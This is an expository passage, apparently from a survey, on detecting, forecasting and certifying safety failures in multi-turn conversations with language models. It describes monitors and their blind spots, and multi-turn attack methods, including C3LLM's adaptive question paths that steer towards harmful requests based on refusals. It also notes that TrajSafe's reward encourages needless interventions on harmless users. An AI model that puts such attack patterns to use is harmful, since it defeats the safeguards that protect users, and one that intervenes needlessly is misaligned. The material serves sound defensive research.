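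Kinds of harm absent from the training data were a bigger problem. When trained without the fact-collecting conversations, CRA-Net ranked every harmful conversation of that kind below every harmless one. The harmless ones were about public figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognisable names than the harmful ones, which were about invented people. The test data partly explain this result, but a deployed monitor would also have to distinguish collecting facts for a biography from compiling a dossier on someone.

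A monitor can rank conversations well and still miss most attacks if its threshold is poorly set. On human-written attacks, CRA-Net ranked a random attack above a random harmless conversation 91.9% of the time. But with the threshold carried over from the artificial data, it caught only 20.7% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. A threshold that caught 90% of them would have flagged 16.2% of the harmless conversations.

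Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold on ordinary chats. They report that CRA-Net DA, with a threshold chosen this way, caught every harmful conversation in the artificial test set and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. But they used the same 1,000 chats to choose the threshold and to count the false alarms. The false-alarm count was also very sensitive to the threshold, since a threshold of 0.476 flagged all 1,000 chats and one of 0.492 flagged none. They list recall as 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, but raising the threshold can't increase recall if both figures describe the same scores on the same conversations.

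### How early the alarm comes

Time to detection measures when the first alarm comes, relative to some event such as the first warning sign, the first harmful reply or the end of the conversation. On the original eight-turn conversations, the first alarm came on average 1.83 turns before the end for CRA-Net and 3.65 turns before the end for CRA-Net DA. But CRA-Net DA also flagged 29.2% of the harmless conversations in that set, against 0.8% for CRA-Net. Detection times can be compared fairly only at equal false-positive rates, because a monitor that raised an alarm in the first turn of every conversation would have the best possible time to detection.

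How early an alarm comes also depends on which event it is measured against. An alarm two turns before the end of a conversation is too late to stop a harmful reply that came earlier. SpecGuard can hold back a reply until it has checked it, so an alarm in the same turn as the harmful reply is early enough. For the user with the gravity theory, there is no obvious moment of failure, so somebody would have to choose one, such as the first message in which he says he will act on the theory.

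### Predicting a failure before it happens

A detector looks for something that has already happened, so a reviewer can check its result against the transcript. A forecast can give earlier warning, but the transcript doesn't yet contain the replies it predicts. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting system called RECAST. After each turn, RECAST estimates the probability that the first unsafe reply will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. It warns when the probabilities for the next three turns add up to more than a threshold, usually 0.5.

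RECAST turns each exchange into a vector and uses the newest vector to look up relevant material from recent and older turns. It combines these into a state, calculates how the state has changed since the previous turn, and bases its forecast on the whole sequence of states and changes.

In one example, a user spends four turns asking about car theft and the devices that prevent it, and the estimated risk stays at 0.11 or below. In turn 5 he asks whether gaps between the devices leave some cars exposed, and the risk jumps to 0.85, two turns before the reply that the researchers labelled as the failure. When they deleted turn 3, which connected particular car models to methods of theft, the risk in turn 5 fell to 0.004, so the warning depended on the history and not just on the latest question.

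Lin and colleagues assembled 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, from public sets of multi-turn attacks. They used language models to lengthen many of the conversations and to rewrite harmful ones as harmless versions on the same topic. In tests, RECAST warned before 88.3% of failures, an average of 2.41 turns ahead, and gave false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. A standard neural network of the same size warned of 87.4% of failures but gave false alarms in 17.9% of harmless conversations.

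Lowering the threshold to 0.3 increased the lead to 3.32 turns and the false-positive rate to 18.6%. False alarms were also more common in longer conversations, rising from 5.3% in those of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more. The lead counts only the failures that RECAST warned of in time, so missed failures don't lower it.

RECAST did much worse when it had to stop attacks. Lin and colleagues ran four automated attack methods against three models and ended each conversation at the first warning. The attacks' success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%, so RECAST stopped about 36% of the attacks that would have succeeded. If timely warnings had come before 88.3% of failures here too, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. RECAST did somewhat better against the two methods represented in its training data (41%) than against the other two (32%), but unfamiliar attacks explain only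 a small part of the gap between 36% and 88.3%. THRD, a defence that uses the history but doesn't forecast, reduced the success rate to 45.7%, so these results don't show that forecasting prevents more harm.

Acting on forecasts also makes them harder to check. If an operator ends every conversation that gets a warning, nobody learns which ones would have ended harmlessly. Running the forecaster on stored conversations avoids this, though it can't show how users would respond to an intervention.

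### Steering the conversation

TrajSafe, which Guo and colleagues presented in June 2026, is a monitor that tries to steer the conversation. Before each reply, it reads the conversation so far and either does nothing or writes an instruction for the assistant. The instruction can be to add a safety note, ask about the user's purpose, limit the detail in the answer, redirect the user towards a safer goal, or refuse. Some false alarms are acceptable in a steering monitor if its interventions do little to hinder harmless users, so the important measures are how much harm remains and how much good help users lose.

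The researchers trained and tested it on HarmAmp, their benchmark of 432 malicious goals and 446 harmless requests that look risky. They kept a malicious goal only if it needed substantial help from a model, led to something usable such as working code, and took at least three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened the goals and rewrote many that failed, and the researchers checked the results.

Training had two stages, both using a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The first stage taught the model the format more than the judgement, using example conversations based on 50 malicious and 50 harmless scenarios. Whenever the monitor in an example intervened, the researchers replaced its choice with a random intervention so that the model would also see the rare ones.

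The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 250 scenarios of each kind. At every turn the monitor proposed two alternatives, and the simulation followed both, producing a tree of conversations up to five turns deep. The reward for each conversation was

R = ½(1 − h) + ½c,

where h is a guard model's score for harmfulness, from 0 to 1, and c rewards restraint. With a harmless user, c is 1 if the monitor never intervenes. Otherwise it is 0.3 times the share of turns left alone, so one needless intervention in five turns cuts the reward from 1 to 0.62 even if nothing harmful happens. With a malicious user, c is 0 for no intervention and 1 for one or two, and it falls by 0.3 for each further one.

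Training with this reward encourages some unnecessary interventions. If the assistant would refuse a malicious user without help, a monitor that stays silent gets a reward of 0.5, while one that intervenes once gets 1.

Guo and colleagues tested the monitor on scenarios excluded from training. Of the methods compared with it, GPT-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model, reduced harm the most on Llama-3.1-8B. It read the conversation up to and including the user's latest message.

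| Assistant | Defence | Malicious conversations with a harmful reply, of 132 | Harmless conversations with a needless refusal, of 146 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 114 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-safeguard | 39 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TrajSafe | 13 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-oss-safeguard | 8 | 78 |
| GPT-5-mini | TrajSafe | 1 | 22 |

This is the best result of the three systems, because harm falls sharply and harmless users lose little. The comparison with the guard model tests the response as well as the detector, though, because the assistant got a fixed warning when the guard model flagged something, while TrajSafe wrote a specific instruction. The reinforcement learning clearly mattered, since 41% of malicious conversations with Llama-3.1-8B still produced harm after the first stage of training alone, compared with 10% after both stages.

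The study doesn't report what share of harmless conversations had at least one intervention. With Llama-3.1-8B, TrajSafe intervened in 5.4% of harmless turns. If those conversations lasted about four turns, the share would be between 5% and 22%. The monitor also intervened on about 13% of the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, even though such questions give no reason to suspect the user. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, with the losses mainly in law and medicine.

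All the users in these tests were simulated, and the malicious ones followed a plan. A real person might lie when asked about his purpose, or leave. The first two running examples differ even more from the tests, because those users have no malicious aim. Asking the second user what she thinks before advising her is the kind of step TrajSafe could learn, but the reward would need to measure harm to her, and a guard model that scores harmful content doesn't do that.

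### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

As with the markers of overreliance, even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Li and colleagues report that SpecGuard had a recall of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.8% on the Chinese conversations in its test. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the Claude conversations they studied. A monitor with SpecGuard's error rates would raise about 37 false alarms for each true one if the harm were that rare. This calculation is only an illustration, because SpecGuard detects jailbreaks, not distorted beliefs.

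In a million conversations, 760 would have the problem, and the monitor would flag 98.4% of them, or about 748. It would also flag 2.8% of the other 999,240, or about 28,000. Only about one in 38 flagged conversations would have the problem. For half of them to have it, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.075%.

A detector in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) has a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%. At the same prevalence, its precision would fall from 93.5% on its balanced test set to about 1.1%.

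A second check on the flagged conversations helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 736 true alarms and 783 false ones would remain. But real checks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both could easily misclassify a novelist's chat about a man who thinks he has overturned physics.

Missed cases are hard to count for the same reason. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a deployed mental-health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing the automatic checks' results. They found no missed cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which puts the rate of such misses below 0.5% of all conversations with 95% confidence. That bound is useful for a common problem, but if a harm affects only 0.076% of conversations, a monitor that missed every case could easily pass the same review.

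### What to do about an alarm

With 37 false alarms for every true one, an intervention does more good than harm on average only if it helps a correctly flagged user more than 37 times as much as it harms a wrongly flagged one. Ending the conversation or locking the account would rarely meet this condition. Offering a crisis line may well meet it when the alarm concerns suicide, because it could save a life and would irritate a wrongly flagged user for only a few seconds. The chatbot in *Beyond Simulations* responds to signs of suicidal thoughts by providing crisis resources.

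For the user with the gravity theory, the system could ask a fresh copy of the model for the most serious objection to the theory, since that copy hasn't read forty turns of praise. The assistant could then include the objection in its next reply. If the alarm is false and he is a physicist with a sound idea, he gets a criticism he can answer.

A monitor should have more evidence of risk before it takes a stronger step. Mishra and colleagues propose starting with a warning and a question about the user's intent, then adding confirmations or other obstacles, then switching to a more cautious model, and ending the session only if the risk persists. This order makes sense for someone trying to extract dangerous instructions. It is less suitable for someone in distress, who may feel rejected by the extra obstacles and can start a new chat, where the score starts at zero.

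Human review is also a serious step, even if the user never notices it. At the rates above, reviewers would read about 28,000 harmless conversations to find 748 harmful ones. Reading the harmless ones would take over 900 hours at two minutes each, and many would be about health, relationships or other things the user had told nobody else.

### The privacy cost of remembering

The operator has to keep information about the user between sessions to stop the score from resetting to zero with every new chat. The argument for keeping it is that the operator can't see harms spread over several sessions, such as the third user's disclosures, otherwise. Operators often store the full transcripts anyway, so a few extra numbers may add little risk, and could even reduce it if a short record lets the operator delete the transcripts sooner. Keeping no record also harms people, although they are harder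 to identify than the victims of a data leak.

The case against such scoring is that a risk score is new personal information, often about mental health, which the user never gave and usually can't see or correct. In the example above, 37 of every 38 people recorded as possibly delusional would be recorded by mistake. An employer, insurer or court that obtained the record would probably not know this. The information-accumulation graph is worse, because it gathers scattered facts about people into the kind of profile that a stalker or thief would otherwise have to assemble. Even the audit record that Mishra and colleagues propose for an alarm can leak confidential information, since their sample names a confidential project. People who know that a system scores their state of mind may stop talking about it, including those who most need help.

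The objections are strongest against detailed records that last indefinitely and lead other people to act. They are much weaker against a record that holds a few yes-or-no facts, expires, and only makes the assistant more careful or shows the user a warning. For slow harms such as dependence, the operator could let users choose whether to have their sessions compared, and could show them the result.

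The decay rate then also affects privacy. With λ = 0.9 per turn, less than 1% of a point remains after 44 turns, which protects the user's privacy but keeps the monitor from detecting a habit that takes months to form. With λ = 0.9 per month, more than a quarter of a point remains after a year. The monitor can then detect dependence, but it also keeps a record of a user's worst week long after she has recovered.

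## Statistical guarantees over many possible conversations

A monitor checks one conversation at a time. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often its conversations will go wrong, including those nobody has had yet.

It is impossible to test every conversation a user could have with a model. If a user asks five different questions from a list of only 100, in any order, there are about 9 billion possible conversations, and running each one once, at one per second, would take nearly 300 years. Each would also need to be run more than once, because the model's replies vary. Engineers can sometimes prove things about a program without running it, but Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lumos* that the equivalent methods for neural networks don't scale to large language models and need access to internal parameters that companies keep private.

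Proving that no conversation ever fails is probably impossible, since a determined search will find a failure in any model. Testers can instead measure how often failures happen. A tester defines a distribution over conversations (a rule that gives each possible conversation a probability), samples conversations from it, has a judge mark each one as a pass or a failure, and calculates a limit on the failure rate.

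### How many conversations a guarantee takes

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent conversations and none fails. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The exact limit is 0.99%, the p that solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. When no conversation fails, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of conversations.

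The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance. One failure in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, from 1.0% with no failures. The lower limit is the failure rate at which a result this bad or worse would have only a 5% chance. Testers who report both limits usually allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which makes each limit a little looser.

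Testing for rare harms takes much larger samples. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. A tester needs about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that common. If none of the 3,900 contains a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,300. But a model with a tenth of that failure rate would still produce at least one failure in 3,900 conversations about a quarter of the time, so a fair test needs a larger sample and has to tolerate a few failures.

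Extrapolation can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that estimates the chance of a harmful reply to each query in a test set, then uses the pattern to predict how high that chance is for the worst query in a larger set. When the researchers tried this on 7,725 queries, the 30% they used for testing reliably predicted the results for the other 70%. But both parts came from the same collection, which included 25 paraphrases of each query, so a forecast for new kinds of query would be less reliable.

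The samples also have to be independent. If 300 clean turns come from ten conversations, the sample size for a conversation-level property is ten, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%. If the property is a user's dependence on the AI, one sample might be six months of one person's chats.

Another problem is that checking the results along the way can raise the probability of a wrong pass. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. A tester plans to pass the system if the first 299 conversations are clean or, if they contain one failure, to continue to 473 and pass it if there are no more. Either result would put the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate below 1%. But having two chances to pass raises the probability of a wrong pass from 5% to 7.6%, and further chances would raise it more. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li,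 Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a limit that stays valid however often the tester checks. It applies not to the overall failure rate but to the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. This is useful to a developer who can fix known problems but worries about unknown ones. The basic version assumes that test inputs come independently from the same fixed distribution as real use.

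All these limits apply to the failures that the judge flags. If the judge misses half of the real failures, a 1% limit on flagged failures becomes a 2% limit on real ones. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a test that corrects for a judge's estimated error rates.

### C3LLM

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, applied this approach to users who pursue a dangerous goal over several turns. Their framework, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful requests in a public benchmark, 28 about chemical or biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, language models named related people or books and wrote questions about them, of which the researchers kept 100. For a request about explosives, one question might be about Alfred Nobel's main contribution to history.

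The questions form a graph. Two questions are neighbours if their similarity score is between 0.4 and 0.8, so neighbours are related without being near-copies. A Markov process then chooses five questions for each conversation. In such a process, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, which here consists of the latest question and the set of questions already used. Wang and colleagues tested four versions:

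- Random questions, each with a 20% chance of having a jailbreak text in front of it.
- A path through the graph, in which each question is a neighbour of the one before. The process picks the last question first and works backwards.
- A path whose last question must be similar to the harmful request.
- An adaptive path that responds to refusals. If the model answers, neighbours at least as close to the harmful request get 2.5 times the weight of the others. If it refuses, the weights are reversed.

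For example, suppose the current question has two unused neighbours closer to the harmful request and three further away. After an answer, the adaptive process moves closer with probability 5/8, or 63%. After a refusal, the probability falls to 2/9.5, or 21%.

In C3LLM's evaluation, GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the information sought by the harmful request, and a conversation failed if any reply did. The property is therefore "no reply reveals the forbidden information", which is turn-decomposable because each reply can be checked separately. C3LLM measures how a conversation affects the chance of a bad reply, but a conversation would pass if five individually harmless replies together gave the forbidden answer.

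Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each request and each version of the process, and calculated a 95% interval from each set of 50. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across requests.

| Model | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, adaptive | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% | 2.8–20.5% |
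| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% | 8.6–31.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% | 37.4–66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% | 72.1–93.5% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% | 65.2–89.2% |

The intervals are wide because 50 is a small sample. Even with no failures, the upper bound is 7.1%. There are 272 intervals for each model, and if each has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, as many as 14 could be wrong on average.

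The lower bounds were often well above the share of the same questions that got a harmful reply when asked alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests substantially underestimate the risk, though they describe the comparison as rough. Part of the gap arises because a conversation has five chances to fail. If each question got a harmful reply 10% of the time regardless of context, 41% of five-question conversations would include at least one. Wang and colleagues also give examples of models refusing a question asked alone but answering it later in a conversation. These are better evidence that context matters, but they don't show how much of the gap context explains.

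### What a lower bound on risk proves

DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 72% means that, for a typical cybercrime request, GPT-4o would label a reply harmful in at least 72% of conversations generated this way. This is much stronger evidence than one successful attack. The bound also applies to skilled attackers, who could copy the sampling method and do at least as well. But it doesn't show how often ordinary users receive harmful replies, because they don't ask these questions.

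A low lower bound on the failure rate is not evidence of safety. Claude Sonnet 4's lower bound for chemical and biological requests is only 0.1%, but the data are also compatible with a failure rate of 10%. At that rate, an attacker who can start again has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The upper bound also doesn't hold for an attacker who thinks of a better strategy. For cybercrime, Claude looked fairly safe against random questions with jailbreaks, but the adaptive process was much more successful with the same 100 questions.

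### Lumos

Lumos is a programming language for writing distributions like these. Chaudhary and colleagues use C3LLM's path method as their main example. The first line of the program sets the confidence level, the number of conversations and the statistical method. The program then picks a random question, one of its neighbours, and an unused neighbour of that neighbour. It sends the three questions to the model in order, each with the conversation so far, and reports whether the judge found all three replies safe. Lumos runs the program the specified number of times and calculates the interval.

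Making the path adaptive takes only a few more lines. Lumos can also compare replies to different prompts, which is necessary to check whether an assistant gives women worse salary advice, as in the earlier example. One program sends prompts that differ only in a person's gender and has a judge check whether the replies mean the same thing.

Writing the distribution as a program makes small differences visible. The Lumos example samples the first question and works forwards, whereas C3LLM samples the last and works backwards. Suppose a central question has four neighbours, which have no other neighbours, and each conversation has two turns. If all choices are equally likely, the central question comes second 80% of the time when working forwards, but first 80% of the time when working backwards. A bound for one distribution therefore doesn't automatically hold for the other.

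Lumos gives each run the same starting state and fresh randomness, but the tester must ensure that outside tools keep the runs independent and identically distributed. The judge needs a new session for each run, and an assistant with memory needs a new account for each conversation. If a company updates its model halfway through the test, the result is invalid. The language also can't determine which distribution the tester should choose or whether the judge is right.

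### Why per-turn guarantees decay

Another approach bounds the probability that each turn is safe and multiplies these bounds. If the next reply is safe with probability at least 99% after any safe history, whatever the user writes, then 50 replies in a row are all safe with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A per-turn classifier's false alarms add up in the same way.

The multiplication relies on the 99% holding after any safe history. An average of 99% over turns would not justify it, because failures on different turns may not be independent, just as a classifier's errors may not be. The risk may also change as a conversation goes on. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on a role-play in which they had to wait without eating. GPT-4o-mini's risk of giving in stayed low and nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first two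 or three minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B's peaked once early and again late.

Sampling whole conversations avoids the decay. If 300 independent conversations of 50 turns each contain no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 1% per conversation, because each conversation counts as one trial however long it is. But this limit holds only for the distribution of conversations the tester sampled, whereas multiplication can cover every user in some large class, including one who adapts to each reply.

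### Modes and safety margins

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) attempts a better guarantee of this kind. It represents the conversation so far as a vector, called its state, and divides the possible states into safe and unsafe. The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the conversation stays safe for k turns against the worst attacker in a limited class.

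Their main idea is to group similar states into modes, and to bound the risk of staying within a mode separately from the risk of moving to another. In their example, a conversation has 20 turns, three of which change the mode. A turn within a mode is safe with probability at least 98%, and a change of mode is safe with probability at least 70%. The whole conversation is then safe with probability at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%. They compare this with the 0.9²⁰, or 12%, that comes from using a single bound of 90% for every turn.

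That comparison is inconsistent, because if a change of mode can be only 70% safe, the worst turn is not 90% safe. Plain multiplication would then give 0.7²⁰, which is below 0.1%. Modes therefore improve the bound more than the example suggests, but only if the attacker can change mode at most three times. If the attacker changes mode every turn, the bound is 0.7²⁰ again.

The second idea, safety persistence, uses the margin, the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has this property if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of the margin. The conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ. Liu and colleagues say this gives a higher bound than plain multiplication when β is greater than p, the worst-case probability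 that the next state is safe.

Under the paper's own definitions, persistence can't improve this bound, though it could still help to explain why a system is safe. "Safe and keeps enough margin" is a stricter condition than "safe", so its guaranteed probability β can't be higher than p, and βᵏ is at most pᵏ. The experiments nevertheless give β as 0.79 and p as 0.78 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so the apparent advantage must come from how the two numbers were estimated.

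Their formula for combining the two ideas has a similar problem. Multiplied out, it equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by β once for each change of mode, so it can't be higher than that bound. Yet for LLaMA-2 over five turns, they report 36% for the combination and 34% for modes alone.

Even taken at face value, the guarantees are weak. The reported bound for GPT-4o is 55% over five turns and 32% over ten, and LLaMA-2's falls to 2% over 20. The guarantees also cover only attackers who change a reference message by at most five characters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes attacks that work through meaning, such as gradually leading the conversation towards a harmful request.

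The experiments don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions either. The theorem needs the worst case over all safe states and permitted messages, because an attacker would choose the worst message, but Liu and colleagues estimated safety within each mode from the share of safe replies to 100 altered prompts. The modes must also cover every safe state, but the researchers built them from 500 safe conversations and set each mode's boundary at the 90th percentile of distances from its centre, which leaves about a tenth of those conversations outside their own mode.

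As support for the bounds, they report that models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, even under gradual attacks. GPT-4o, for example, stayed safe in 78% of five-turn attacks. These tests could have refuted the bounds if an attack had succeeded too often, but they can't confirm them, because the bounds cover the worst possible attack and the tests covered only a few. The gradual attacks followed fixed templates, which Liu and colleagues describe as weaker than the original adaptive attack.

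Their most durable result may be the proof that, without some assumption about how turns are related, no general guarantee can beat plain multiplication, because in some systems each turn is an independent risk. To get a better guarantee, researchers have to identify a property that makes later turns safer than the worst case and show that actual models have it.

### What "certified" covers

Each certified result applies to a particular combination of model version, distribution of conversations and judge, rather than to a model in general. Changing the distribution raised Claude Sonnet 4's median lower bound for cybercrime from 2.8% to 19.5%. Changing the judge from a list of keywords to a neural classifier raised LLaMA-2's measured safety under gradual attack from 55% to 59%. A bound for Claude Sonnet 4 is also not reliable for its successors, or for the same model with different instructions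 from the developer.

The distribution is the hardest of the three to settle, because users react to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example comparing two models, in which every user starts by asking for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the better model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder. In the second turn, 80 of its 90 remaining users ask for a difficult email, compared with 10 of 90 for the other model. The better model therefore has a lower success rate in that turn, 72% against 83%, even though it is at least as good at both kinds of email. A safety test could go wrong in the same way if a warmer or more capable assistant attracts more personal questions.

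A guarantee is still possible. A distribution can include a rule for how users react, as C3LLM's adaptive process does, so that the model being tested helps determine the conversation. Whether such a rule resembles real people is a separate problem. A guarantee can also allow for some difference between the test distribution and real use. If no set of conversations is more than 5 percentage points more likely in real use than in the test, a failure limit of 1% in the test becomes 6% in real use. But nobody has a good way to measure that difference for free conversation, and an allowance of 5 points would be useless for a harm that affects 1 in 1,300 conversations.

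Real conversations with an earlier model are a reasonable starting point. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new OpenAI models write the next reply in such conversations and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those after release. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the test environment differed from the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' reactions to a new model may therefore matter less than Li's example suggests, at least between similar models. However, the graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so the study can't show whether the same is true of slow changes in users' beliefs or habits.

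After release, a developer can sample conversations between the new model and its users, which show how users react to it. The developer can then calculate a bound on the failure rate without guessing how people will behave. However, the bound applies only to the period sampled, and some users will already have had the conversations that failed.

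## Testing with simulated users, recorded conversations and people

To estimate how often a model's conversations will go wrong, a developer needs test conversations, which require user messages. A tester can write these messages in advance, have a language model generate them during the conversation, take them from logs of conversations with an earlier model, or recruit people to write them, and each method reveals some failures but misses others.

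| Design | Source of the user's messages | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Written in advance | Bad replies to a known series of messages | How the model's replies would change the user's next message |
| Simulated user | A language model that reads the replies | Failures that develop as both sides respond to each other | Human reactions that the simulator lacks |
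| Recorded conversation | Logs of an earlier model | How often the next reply goes wrong in realistic conversations | What the user would do after that reply |
| Human study | Recruited people | Changes in people's beliefs, habits and well-being | Rare harms, and harms that take longer than the study |

### Why a fixed script can't show the user's reaction

Suppose a tester makes a script from a conversation that went badly for the user with the gravity theory. In turn 10 the user writes, "Now that we know it's a breakthrough, help me write to the institute." The new model may have told him in turn 3 that a known measurement contradicts the theory. A real user might then have argued, looked up the measurement or lost interest, but in the script he still celebrates in turn 10. From turn 4 onwards, the test measures how the model treats a user who ignores everything it tells him.

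In a real conversation, the user's tenth message depends on the model's nine earlier replies. A script fixes the user's messages in advance, so the replies cannot affect the user for better or worse. Scripted tests therefore don't measure how well a model prevents bad conversations by talking people out of false beliefs.

Some tests also keep the assistant's earlier replies fixed and let the new model write only the last one. In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes its offline tests as typically very long conversations "seeded with undesired behavior from past models". This is a good way to test recovery, because the new model has to correct a theory that earlier replies inflated. It doesn't show whether the new model would have inflated the theory itself.

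A model can be good at recovery and bad at prevention. Suppose model A recovers in 80% of seeded conversations and model B in 60%, so A scores higher on the seeded test. In their own conversations, A inflates the user's theory 50% of the time and B 5%. If a conversation ends badly only when the model inflates the theory and then fails to recover, 10% of A's conversations end badly, compared with 2% of B's.

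Fixed scripts make models easy to compare because every model gets the same messages. But Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Evaluation with Cognitive Reasoning for Multi-turn Safety of Large Language Models* that fixed test sets easily end up in models' training data, which makes later scores unreliable.

### Continuing recorded conversations

Recorded conversations give a more realistic starting point. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used Williams and colleagues' method and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in users' conversations with GPT-5.5. From the results, OpenAI predicted that violations of its mental-health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%.

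OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last replies and compared the results with the originals. For disallowed content, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That is accurate enough to be useful, and scripts and adversarial simulated users can't provide rates like these. But GPT-5.5 had shaped each conversation up to the last reply. If the new model is warmer from the first turn, its users will have different conversations.

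Anthropic has tested how models respond to suicide and self-harm in single requests, multi-turn conversations, and older real conversations that a new model had to continue. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses for three models from 2025.

| Model | Single requests with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |
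| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so comparing scores across a row reveals little about the effect of conversation length. Comparing models within a column is more informative. Their scores differ by only 1.5 percentage points on single requests, but by 30 on multi-turn conversations and 55 on continued real conversations. The three models would seem almost equally safe if they were tested only on single requests.

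### Simulated users in laboratory tests

OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health in an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card. It now also tests these areas, along with self-harm, using simulated users who respond to the model. Each score is the percentage of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. The scores don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use, because the simulated users are realistic but adversarial and OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly.

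| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all three topics, and GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest self-harm score of the five. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three, while two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors.

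GPT-5.2 scored better than GPT-5.1 on mental health and emotional reliance, both in OpenAI's tests with fixed conversations and in its tests with simulated users. In the earlier, fixed tests, which were built from difficult real conversations, the thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 68.4% and 91.5% on mental health, and 78.5% and 95.5% on emotional reliance. Two models are too few to show that the two kinds of test usually agree. The fixed tests also grade only the final reply, while the simulated-user tests average over all replies.

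The GPT-6 Astra card also describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's harmful intent, but typically no single message does. These tests come close to checking a property of the whole conversation. Astra improved significantly on them, with and without the safety notes that carry warning signs between conversations.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show that single-turn and multi-turn results don't always change together. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. In July, Anthropic introduced a multi-turn test on election integrity, in which Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

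A model's behavior also depends on the instructions it receives. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed this by changing the models' instructions on claude.ai. Developers who use the same models without those instructions may not get the improvement.

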